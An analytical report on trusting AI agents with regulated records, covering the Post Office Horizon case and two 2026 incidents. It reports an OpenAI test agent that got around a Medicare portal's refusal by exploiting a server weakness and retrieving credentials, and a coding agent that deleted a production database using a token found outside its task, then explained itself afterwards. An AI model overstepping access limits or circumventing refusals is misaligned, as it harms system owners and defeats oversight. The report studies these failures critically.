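# Whether AI systems can be trusted to read and write in banking, health and other regulated systems when their errors cannot be explained

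## What it means for an AI system to read and write regulated records

An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, calling tools such as databases, websites and payment interfaces. A chatbot can answer a question about an overdraft fee, but an agent can also look up the account, waive the fee and send the letter. All the major US banks now use agents, in areas including wealth management and payments, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. The main attraction is saving labour. Infobae's *Los bancos reducen el trabajo manual con agentes de IA* (2026) cites an example from the consultancy McKinsey, in which a US bank cut manual work in one internal review by 40 to 50 per cent while its human architects kept the final sign-off.

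Agents also make mistakes, some of which nobody can explain. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), even the developers of AI models often cannot meaningfully explain how their models behave or anticipate how they will fail. An unexplained error matters much more in a bank ledger or a patient's chart than in a film recommendation, because other people and systems act on these records and the records have legal force.

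### One request, from message to log

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, a set of tools, and instructions. Suppose a customer types into her bank's app that she has moved to 14 Mill Lane and wants her address changed. The bank is imaginary, but the sequence follows *Function calling*, OpenAI's documentation for developers.

The bank's application sends the model the customer's message, the bank's instructions and a list of tools. One tool looks up a customer record and another updates an address. Each comes with a description and some blanks to fill in. The model then outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that contains the name of the address tool and the new address. Nothing at the bank changes until the application, which is ordinary software, carries out the call.

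Before the application changes an address, it should check that the agent's credential allows address changes, that the customer has logged in, and that the record is hers. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the software already has, so the application should take the customer number from her login session to prevent the model from getting it wrong. A thief might change a customer's address to intercept a new bank card, so the bank may also require human approval, meaning that a named person must accept the proposed action before it takes effect.

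If the checks pass, the application replaces the old address in the database and logs the time, agent, tool, values, result and any approver's name. It then sends the result back to the model, which produces either a confirmation for the customer or another tool call. The loop runs until the task ends.

Now suppose the model's tool call contained 41 Mill Lane. The permission check passes because the agent may change addresses and the customer is who she claims to be. The database accepts the entry because 41 Mill Lane exists. The log accurately records 41. All the conventional software has worked as intended, but the customer's next bank card goes to a stranger.

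### Read access, write access and the system of record

Read access is permission to look at records without changing them. Write access is permission to create, change or delete records, or to start an action such as a payment or a medical order. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that many banks allow certain AI tools only limited, read-only access to customer accounts.

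The permissions in an agent's credential determine whether it can write, whatever the policy document says. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is read-only according to policy but can write because its credential has write permissions. The paper is a working draft whose lead author is a former acting head of the main US regulator of national banks.

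A system of record is the database whose entries an institution and the law treat as authoritative, such as a bank ledger or a patient chart. Once our customer's wrong address, 41 Mill Lane, is in the system of record, the card printer, the statement run and the fraud checks all use it, and a clerk who later checks her complaint against the database will find a record that contradicts it. The same error in a draft email would do no damage if somebody corrected it before sending.

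An AI agent with read-only access to sensitive records can still disclose them. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* recounts how an agent with read-only access to the bank accounts of Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, posted his checking and savings balances to his company's Slack, along with the costs of a house project. The read-only limit kept the agent from changing anything at the bank, but it did not stop the agent from sharing what it read there. Anyone who grants an agent read access to sensitive records needs to know where else that agent can write.

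A wrong summary can also do harm, even when nothing is disclosed. For example, a doctor might ask an agent to condense a long chart before an appointment, then prescribe penicillin because the summary left out an allergy recorded in the chart. General evidence on medical errors gives only a loose idea of how often this might happen. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions, but answering questions is a different task from summarising a chart, and the models have improved quickly. They also note that users tend to trust confident-sounding output, which makes the doctor less likely to check the chart.

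Still, write errors are generally worse than read errors, and how much worse depends on reversibility, which is how far someone can undo an action and its effects. Hsu and colleagues sort the actions of financial agents into twelve classes by reversibility, and nine of these show the range.

| Class of action | Examples | Grade given by Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable |
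| Draft for a person | Emails, memos, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| Write internally | Case notes, updates to customer-management records | Reversible |
| Submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| Transact within bounds | Place a hold, block a card | Partially reversible |
| Move funds | Release a wire, settle a trade | Irreversible |
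| File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |

These grades describe changes to the record better than they describe the consequences. The address change looks like an internal write, and the bank can restore the old address in a second. But if the bank mailed the card to the wrong address on Tuesday and the customer complained on Friday, restoring the address does not bring the card back. The consequences become harder to reverse each day the error goes unnoticed.

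With money and drugs too, correcting a record may not undo the effects of the error. When a bank posts a payment by mistake, it can add a correcting entry to its own ledger, but the recipient still has to return the money. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink of Wealth.com said in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. Lohrfink's company sells wealth-planning software, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but Hsu and colleagues also grade wires as irreversible. A doctor can cancel a prescription before the pharmacy fills it, but correcting the chart after the patient has swallowed the tablets does not undo the dose.

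OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as write access and whether its actions can be reversed. It also advises them to keep human oversight of irreversible or high-stakes actions until confidence in the agent grows. This oversight works only if the human is paying attention. Hsu and colleagues would check the approval log for signs that reviewers take time, edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If the log shows reflexive approval instead, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself, whatever its settings.

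### What makes a record regulated

Four obligations set a regulated record apart from a company's ordinary files. The institution has a legal duty to keep the record accurate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires accurate personal data and lets people demand corrections. The institution must also keep an audit trail showing who looked at or changed what, and when. Some person or office has to answer for the result. Anyone harmed by an error has a right to redress, such as an investigation, a correction or compensation.

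These obligations still apply when software does the work. According to McKinsey, as reported by Infobae, an agent that takes part in lending has to follow fair-lending rules just as a loan officer does, and final responsibility rests with the bank and the person who supervises the deployment. When a regulator or customer asks, the bank should be able to show the data the agent used, the policies that applied, the action it took and the authorisation for it.

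That list does not include why the model produced its output. Some decisions do legally require reasons (a US lender that refuses credit must state the main ones), but much of the law on records concerns whether a record is right, who changed it and who will fix it. An institution can often meet those requirements without understanding its model. Whether it should be content with that is harder to answer, and depends on what "explaining" an error means.

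### Three grades of explanation

If an ordinary program had turned 14 into 41, a programmer could run it again on the same message, follow it step by step, and in principle find the line of code that swapped the digits. Fixing that line would stop the error, and the bank could also find everyone else whose address had passed through it. In practice, large old systems can be very hard to trace, and an institution may not try.

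A trained network has no such line. Instead of developers writing its rules, training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are mostly good. A developer who has kept the input and the settings can often run the network again and inspect every multiplication. But the network spreads what it represents across many units, so there may be no single place that stores the house number. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Interpretability research tries to explain the parameters in terms a person can follow, but it has so far given only partial answers.

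So an account of an AI error can be more or less good, and it helps to separate three grades.

The best explanation of an error is a **traced cause**, a specific fault that accounts for it. Some errors by AI agents can be explained this way, because much of an agent is ordinary software. Annica Benning, another user in Mint's report, says that her shopping agent bought a bikini she had never approved. Her explanation is that the agent sends an approval link for credit-card purchases, and this one used store credit. If she is right, the fault is a gap in one rule, which the developer can close.

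A **statistical reason** is weaker because it describes a general tendency without explaining the single case. Knowing that agents fail more often on longer tasks is useful, but it does not explain why this long task failed and yesterday's succeeded. The explanation for Mac's Slack post seems to be of this kind. His agent had mixed up chat groups with similar names, and he blamed an ambiguous instruction. Similar names and vague instructions plausibly make such mix-ups more likely, but neither explains why the agent chose the wrong group that day. The agent's developers told Mac that they had fixed the problem. They may have traced the cause, or added a safeguard that catches such posts whatever their cause.

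An error may also have no explanation at all. The customer's message was short and clear, the model has handled thousands like it, and when the developer runs the message again, the answer is 14.

An error is unexplained if nobody, including the developer, can identify a cause specific enough to predict or prevent similar errors. This definition covers every error with no explanation at all and most errors with only a statistical explanation.

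### Explaining, reconstructing and predicting

Reconstruction means establishing from logs what a system did and in what order. For the address change, the log shows that the customer typed 14, the tool call contained 41, and no person reviewed it. This rules out the customer, the database and the bank's staff as the source of the error, which may be all she needs for her claim against the bank, but it does not explain why the model produced 41.

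Reconstructing what an agent did requires a reliable log, and an agent with enough access could alter the log. Hindustan Times, citing unnamed people in and around the industry, reports that US banks have been separating activity records more firmly from their agents for this reason. An agent's own explanation cannot replace the log. When Mac demanded to know what had happened, the agent gave an explanation and apologized for choosing the "wrong audience". The same system that wrote the Slack post generated this explanation, which might be correct but is not a record of what caused the post.

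The bank can predict how often its agent will make errors without knowing what causes them. Suppose it tests the agent thoroughly and finds a failure rate, the share of actions that go wrong in a defined way, of one wrong address in every thousand changes. If the bank handles 100,000 changes a year, it can expect about 100 errors and hire people to deal with them, although it cannot say which customers they will affect or why. It can also use ordinary software to compare the number in the customer's message with the number in the tool call, which would stop the swap even if nobody had explained it. This kind of check is easy for an address but much harder for a summary of a 300-page chart, which has no short correct answer to compare against.

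An error rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next, and test conditions may not match real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

An institution therefore needs assurance, meaning independently checkable evidence that a system will stay within stated limits in actual use. A developer's general claim about a model is not enough, because the risk depends on the credentials, tools and controls around the model. Hsu and colleagues therefore tie their assessments to the particular deployment, and they distinguish what an institution asserts about its agent from what it has tested and what an outsider has tested. Evidence about the models themselves remains thin. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet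 give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, although engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to give assurances of this kind.

The question for any such system is what access it should have, for which actions, and on what evidence. That evidence can include a traced cause for an error, a measured failure rate, a reliable log or a tested way to undo mistakes. How much of each is enough will differ between an agent that drafts a letter and one that releases a wire transfer or renews a prescription.

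## The Post Office Horizon case: unexplained shortfalls blamed on people

Wrong entries in a system of record, with no AI involved, led to what the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls one of the largest miscarriages of justice in modern English history. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters ran most branches as self-employed contractors, often from a counter in their own shop. They entered each sale, deposit and pension payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, it had a shortfall.

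Many sub-postmasters could not explain their shortfalls. One of them, Pamela Stubbs, had a good record of more than two decades at her branch. An early ruling in the sub-postmasters' lawsuit, the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation*, describes repeated attempts to work out how her shortfalls had arisen. Post Office staff asked Fujitsu for an explanation, but none of those staff gave evidence, so the judge could not establish what they had known.

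A shortfall became a debt when a sub-postmaster closed the books. At the end of each trading period, she had to declare the cash in the safe and accept the resulting balance before the branch could trade in the next one. From 2005, the screen let her make up a shortfall immediately or "settle centrally", which moved the sum to an account with the Post Office. The screen had no button for disputing the figure. She could ring a helpline to dispute it, but the Post Office often pursued her for the money anyway.

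Some sub-postmasters declared that they had the amount of cash Horizon expected, hoping the error would correct itself. Their declarations were false, so the Post Office could prosecute them for false accounting even when it could not show that anyone had taken money. It brought many of these cases itself as a private prosecutor, so it was the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor at once.

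According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, which covers the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, about 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 escaped conviction. About 236 went to prison, and thousands more lost their contracts or had them suspended. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports that the inquiry linked 13 suicides to the scandal and that at least 59 people told it they had contemplated suicide.

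More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. On 16 December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that Horizon had contained bugs, errors and defects. The Post Office had already agreed to pay the claimants £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

### How one cash delivery became a £24,000 shortfall

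One defect considered by the court is named after Dalmellington, a Scottish village where it came to light in 2015. The sub-postmaster there was moving £8,000 in cash from her main branch to an outreach branch, a part-time counter serving another community. When the cash arrived, she scanned its barcoded pouch and pressed Enter to record that the money had come in.

The screen should then have closed. It stayed open, so she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same pouch again each time.

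| Times she pressed Enter | Cash Horizon recorded | Cash actually delivered | False shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 2 | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| 3 | £24,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| 4 | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

Horizon's arithmetic was correct, but three of the four deliveries it added up had never happened, so the balance included £24,000 that had never existed. To anyone who saw only the balance, this looked the same as £24,000 missing from the safe.

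The error was easy to spot in the individual entries, which showed one pouch arriving four times. Reconstructing what had happened was enough to clear the sub-postmaster, even before anybody knew why the screen had stayed open. Knowing the cause mattered for repairing the software and finding other victims. Fujitsu searched for the same pattern and found 112 duplicates going back about five years, most of them corrected at the time.

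A sub-postmaster with a less obvious error had a much harder task. She could print reports on her own branch, but Fujitsu held the fuller audit records, and only the Post Office could request them. The Post Office often demanded money without requesting those records.

The Post Office also did not reliably disclose the defects it knew about. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but left it in the central accounts. Notes of the meeting record a concern that news of the bug could affect ongoing court cases and help branches to blame Horizon. That year the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, for theft. Her defence argued that Horizon might be at fault, but the jury did not hear about this bug, and she went to prison.

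City AM reports that Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, has found that Fujitsu employees knew of bugs and that Post Office officials should have known. He deferred his conclusions on blame to a later volume, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the police have interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest under caution and aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

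### Write access that the Post Office denied

Fujitsu's support engineers, as well as sub-postmasters and their staff, had write access to branch accounts. The engineers could insert, change and delete transactions remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. For years the Post Office told sub-postmasters, journalists and politicians that this was impossible. The lawsuit and the testimony of Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, finally established that the engineers could do it.

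The denial mattered because the Post Office's accusations usually relied on elimination. If the software was sound and only people in the branch could alter its accounts, a shortfall had to come from their theft or carelessness. Remote access meant that people outside the branch also had to be ruled out, but a sub-postmaster could not ask about remote changes that she did not know were possible.

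In the version of Horizon that ran until 2010, engineers could insert a transaction through the branch's own counter, so that it appeared to be the sub-postmaster's work. They probably did this mostly to repair damaged data, but a correction could itself be wrong, and it would then be evidence against a sub-postmaster who had not made it.

### The presumption that the computer was right

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden on the party relying on a document produced by a computer. The document was inadmissible unless that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate,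 and that the computer had been operating properly or any malfunction had not affected the document's contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law, recommended repealing section 69, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, after which the prosecution must prove that it worked. This was hard for a sub-postmaster because the evidence she needed was in Fujitsu's fault reports and audit data, and her opponent controlled access to both. She had to give grounds for doubting Horizon before she could see the records most likely to contain those grounds.

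It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case in which anyone quoted it against a sub-postmaster. The burden of proof could also shift in other ways. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. In January 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. Castleton, who had no lawyer, lost and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay more than £300,000 in costs.

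Restoring section 69 might not have prevented Misra's conviction either. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution at her trial, and a similar witness could presumably have vouched for the computer under the old rule. A duty to prove that a system worked does little good if a court accepts the supplier's word as proof.

### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. In September 2026 it was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". The ministry proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI. Its examples were accounting systems like Horizon and automated reports based on what hospital staff enter into handheld devices. The reform would exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely captures, such as text messages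 and photographs. The ministry was concerned that, because so many prosecutions involve computer evidence, the courts could struggle if the prosecution had to prove every device reliable.

Some members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. An amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have abolished the presumption. If a party reasonably challenged computer evidence, the court would have had to be satisfied that it was reliable before admitting it. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also relayed her account of stricter rules abroad: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany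 requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India authenticates evidence through a statutory process. He pointed out that the criminal courts in these countries were still functioning.

Procedural rules could require earlier disclosure of fault reports and logs, but it is doubtful that they could remove the presumption about computers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed in June that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law. Criminal rules would also not help someone like Castleton, whose case was civil, a gap that was also raised in the Lords debate.

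The European Union has gone further for some civil claims. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that a court may order the defendant to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. Such a rule would have addressed the sub-postmasters' central difficulty, because withholding the fault reports would have counted against the Post Office. But the directive compensates people for corrupted data only if they do not use the data professionally, so it probably would not cover a sub-postmaster's branch accounts. The Law Commission opened a consultation on similar British rules on 8 October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027.

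### How far the lessons apply to AI agents

Horizon was conventional software. Engineers traced the cause of the Dalmellington fault, and those with the right access could repair it and look for other branches it had affected. The sub-postmasters suffered because people who knew about faults, or could have found them, did not tell those who needed to know.

When a trained model makes an error, there may be nobody who knows why. In the case of the bank customer whose agent changed 14 Mill Lane to 41, a court could order the bank and the developer to hand over everything they had. She would get the log, the test results and any reports of similar errors, but she might still never learn what caused the change.

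The old legal test also fits AI models badly. When the model produced 41, no component had broken and nobody had misused it, so a bank could argue that its computer was "operating properly" and that the entry should stand. The withdrawn Lords amendment would have worked better here because its test was whether the evidence was reliable, and a system that is working properly can still produce unreliable evidence.

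Even so, the customer can win her case without knowing the cause, as the Dalmellington sub-postmaster could. She needs the log, which contains both her message and the agent's tool call. The bank should give it to her when she first complains, without waiting for a lawsuit. A log is less decisive when an agent has summarized a long medical chart, but the patient could at least compare the summary with the original chart.

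The log must also show who made each change. If an agent works through a clerk's account, its mistakes will appear under the clerk's name, much as Fujitsu's insertions appeared under the sub-postmaster's name. Each agent needs its own identity in the records, and so does each engineer who can alter the records. The institution should also tell anyone it accuses who else had write access.

Even before a case reaches court, an institution that cannot explain a discrepancy should not assume that the customer or clerk caused it. If a thief blames the AI agent, the institution can still prove the theft with evidence from outside the disputed record, such as a payment into the suspect's own account. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2021, when it quashed 39 convictions in which the prosecution had depended on Horizon's reliability and upheld three in which it had not.

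A low failure rate cannot replace that evidence. The bank in the earlier example has an agent that gets one address change in a thousand wrong, or about 100 a year. If another 50 customers mistype their own address and blame the bank, and everyone affected complains, the bank will receive about 150 complaints. A manager who rejects them all because the agent is 99.9 per cent accurate will reject about 100 justified complaints.

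## A Medicare portal and a deleted database: agents failing in live systems

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into an Australian government server, read internal files and wrote some of its own. The agency in charge of the server did not find out for twelve weeks, much as sub-postmasters did not know for years that Fujitsu's engineers could alter their accounts. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted an American software company's production database in nine seconds. Both agents were doing routine work, and nobody had asked them to take these actions.

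### A research question about skin medicines

Services Australia administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It also runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal where researchers look up totals such as spending on subsidised medicines. Officials say this portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims and personal information, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

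OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products and that it did not intend to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's statement. OpenAI gives such models research questions like those users might ask, which they are supposed to answer from published statistics. This agent had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

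*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) is a timeline of the incident based on emails and texts that a minister released to parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. When the portal refused some of its requests, it found a weakness that let it run commands on the server without an account or password. It examined source code and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It also wrote files to the server, although OpenAI's first email to Services Australia mentioned only a small test file.

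OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. The portal held none, and storing them in a separate system protected patients. The incident does not show what the agent would have done if it had been able to reach patient records.

OpenAI's review also found activity at three other agencies. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, at first called these contacts "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That seemed too generous a few days later, when OpenAI said in a fuller statement that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system in Victoria, and had tried but failed to get around access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

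### Why nobody noticed for so long

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, an AI platform, and OpenAI begins reviewing earlier activity |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public |
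| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

Services Australia's monitoring missed the breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The portal was an old system with no sensitive data, so it probably received less attention than the systems that pay claims.

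OpenAI's eight-week delay in noticing is more surprising, because it ran the agent and had records of its activity. It found the incident only when it went back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for internet activity they are not meant to engage in. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but it also means that OpenAI's agents were still getting into government systems months after the Medicare breach.

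OpenAI then waited another four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Marles in San Francisco on 1 September, nine days before the email, according to RTVI's *«Не принял отказ»*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours because Services Australia checked the mailbox once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

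If OpenAI's later public statement is right, the email was also wrong on an important point. After four weeks of checking the facts, OpenAI told Services Australia in the email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them immediately.

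Kwon now promises to notify affected organisations even when OpenAI has only partial information. This is an improvement, but early notices will contain more mistakes of this kind. Recipients should treat these notices as provisional and assume that credentials have been compromised until someone has checked.

### The cause, according to OpenAI and the government

Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the portal blocked it. Marles said it had chosen to "scale the fence". OpenAI said the model had difficulty getting the information and then took unauthorised actions, which Kwon called accidental and "not super-sophisticated". The accounts match on what the agent did, but none includes a cause specific enough to predict when another agent will do the same.

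How the agent got access to the files is easier to explain. Services Australia had not given it permission to see them, but the agency's server had a weakness, and OpenAI had connected an experimental model to the internet without the company's usual safeguards. Either could have prevented the breach, Services Australia by securing the server or OpenAI by keeping those safeguards in place.

No one has yet explained why the model looked for a way in instead of replying that the figure was unavailable. One plausible reason is that its training rewarded answers without penalising the methods used to get them. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says tests should focus on the pathways agents take to a result, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). But even if the training did encourage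 this behaviour, that would explain why a break-in was more likely, not why this one happened.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack offers some evidence that the missing safeguards affected the model's choices as well as its access. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when they run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and "can" suggests that the drop is smaller in some conditions. Even a hundredfold drop may leave many break-ins. If one run in 100,000 had led to a break-in before, for example, there would still be 100 break-ins in a billion runs.

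### What has followed

The government set up a taskforce, opened a forensic investigation, and decided to move the portal's data to a newer, better-protected site. It has also published the statistics that were not public in June, so the agent could now answer at least part of its question legitimately.

The taskforce is considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Government sources thought this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* (2026), which also relays the ABC's reporting. Offences of unauthorised computer access usually depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when nobody at the company meant the agent to break in. The government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. Its priorities include making developers responsible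 for what their autonomous agents do. Under such a rule, OpenAI would be responsible for the breach whether or not it could explain the model's choice. The government is also considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the hearing they would welcome.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It has added network restrictions and promised an Australian task force with independent experts. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the company's review of past tests goes back to November 2025, covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the hearing that it had searched its records and found no unauthorised access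 to Australian government systems.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for rental businesses, mainly car-rental firms, to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, posted on X that an AI agent had deleted the company's production database the previous afternoon. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) and Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* both quote the post at length. Most of the known details come from Crane, who had reason to emphasise his suppliers' mistakes over his own.

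The agent ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers test changes away from real customers, when it came across a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, rather than stopping to report the mismatch.

To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The volume contained the production database, which held the real records of PocketOS's customers.

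Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway never warned him that the token also gave control over everything else in the account, including the power to delete production storage. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. It kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too. Railway's documentation mentioned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane says this was buried.

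The next morning, car-rental operators arrived at their lots and had no booking records. PocketOS still had a full backup from three months earlier, so its customers began rebuilding the missing months from payment logs, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, replied to Crane on X that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had tests for this. Crane said that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He later confirmed that the data was back.

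Nobody lost their savings or missed a treatment when PocketOS's database was deleted, and a well-run bank or hospital would keep backups where a single token could not reach them. But many banks and hospitals also rely on software companies like PocketOS. The rental firms that used PocketOS had not chosen Cursor, Claude or Railway, and they may not have known that their supplier used a coding agent. A clinic that rents its appointment system from a software company could lose its records in the same way.

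The agent deleted the storage underneath the database, so any rule in PocketOS's software about who could delete a booking made no difference. A hospital could give its clinical agents read-only access to patient charts and still lose those charts to a coding agent that can delete the disk they are stored on.

The token, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups explain how one command could do so much damage, but not why the agent sent it. Coding agents must often run into credential problems, and presumably they nearly always do something less drastic. Anthropic or Cursor could recreate the session and run it a thousand times to measure how often the agent makes the deletion, but that would not necessarily reveal the cause.

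### The agent's account of what it did

When Crane's team asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not verified this or read Railway's documentation, and it said it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane called this a written confession, though some parts of it are much better evidence than others.

PocketOS can check several of the statements against the log, which should show whether the agent opened the documentation, whether it examined the volume first, and whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The model normally receives the text of the earlier session with each new question, so the agent could get these points right just as a person reading the log could.

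The agent's claim to have broken "every principle" is an exaggeration if it was referring mainly to the rule it quoted. That rule prohibits destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command. The agent stretched the rule to cover the deletion by arguing that deleting a database was even worse, which is sensible. NDTV reports that the project also had explicit rules against deletion without permission, which fit the case better.

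The agent's claim that it guessed is the hardest to check. It implies that the model treated the command's effect as uncertain and went ahead anyway. An explanation written afterwards for an upset user may just be the kind of text that fits the conversation. Reasoning that the agent wrote out before running the command would be somewhat better evidence, though how faithfully such reasoning reflects what drives a model is still a research question. One way to test the explanation would be to show the model an altered log in which the agent had read the documentation and checked the volume before deleting it. If the model still said that it had guessed, its original explanation would be very weak evidence that it had.

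Such apologies are not unusual. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, apologised after deleting 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An institution can use an agent's explanation to decide which parts of the log to examine first, but should not record it as the cause in an incident report.

### Were these ordinary access-control failures?

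Arguably, neither incident requires a special theory of AI. A human hacker could have used the weakness in the Medicare portal, and a careless contractor could have deleted the PocketOS volume with the same token. Security engineers already know the remedies: repair old servers, limit each token to its purpose, and keep backups elsewhere. Any one of several such measures would have prevented most of the harm regardless of the model's tendencies, and without anyone needing to understand the model first.

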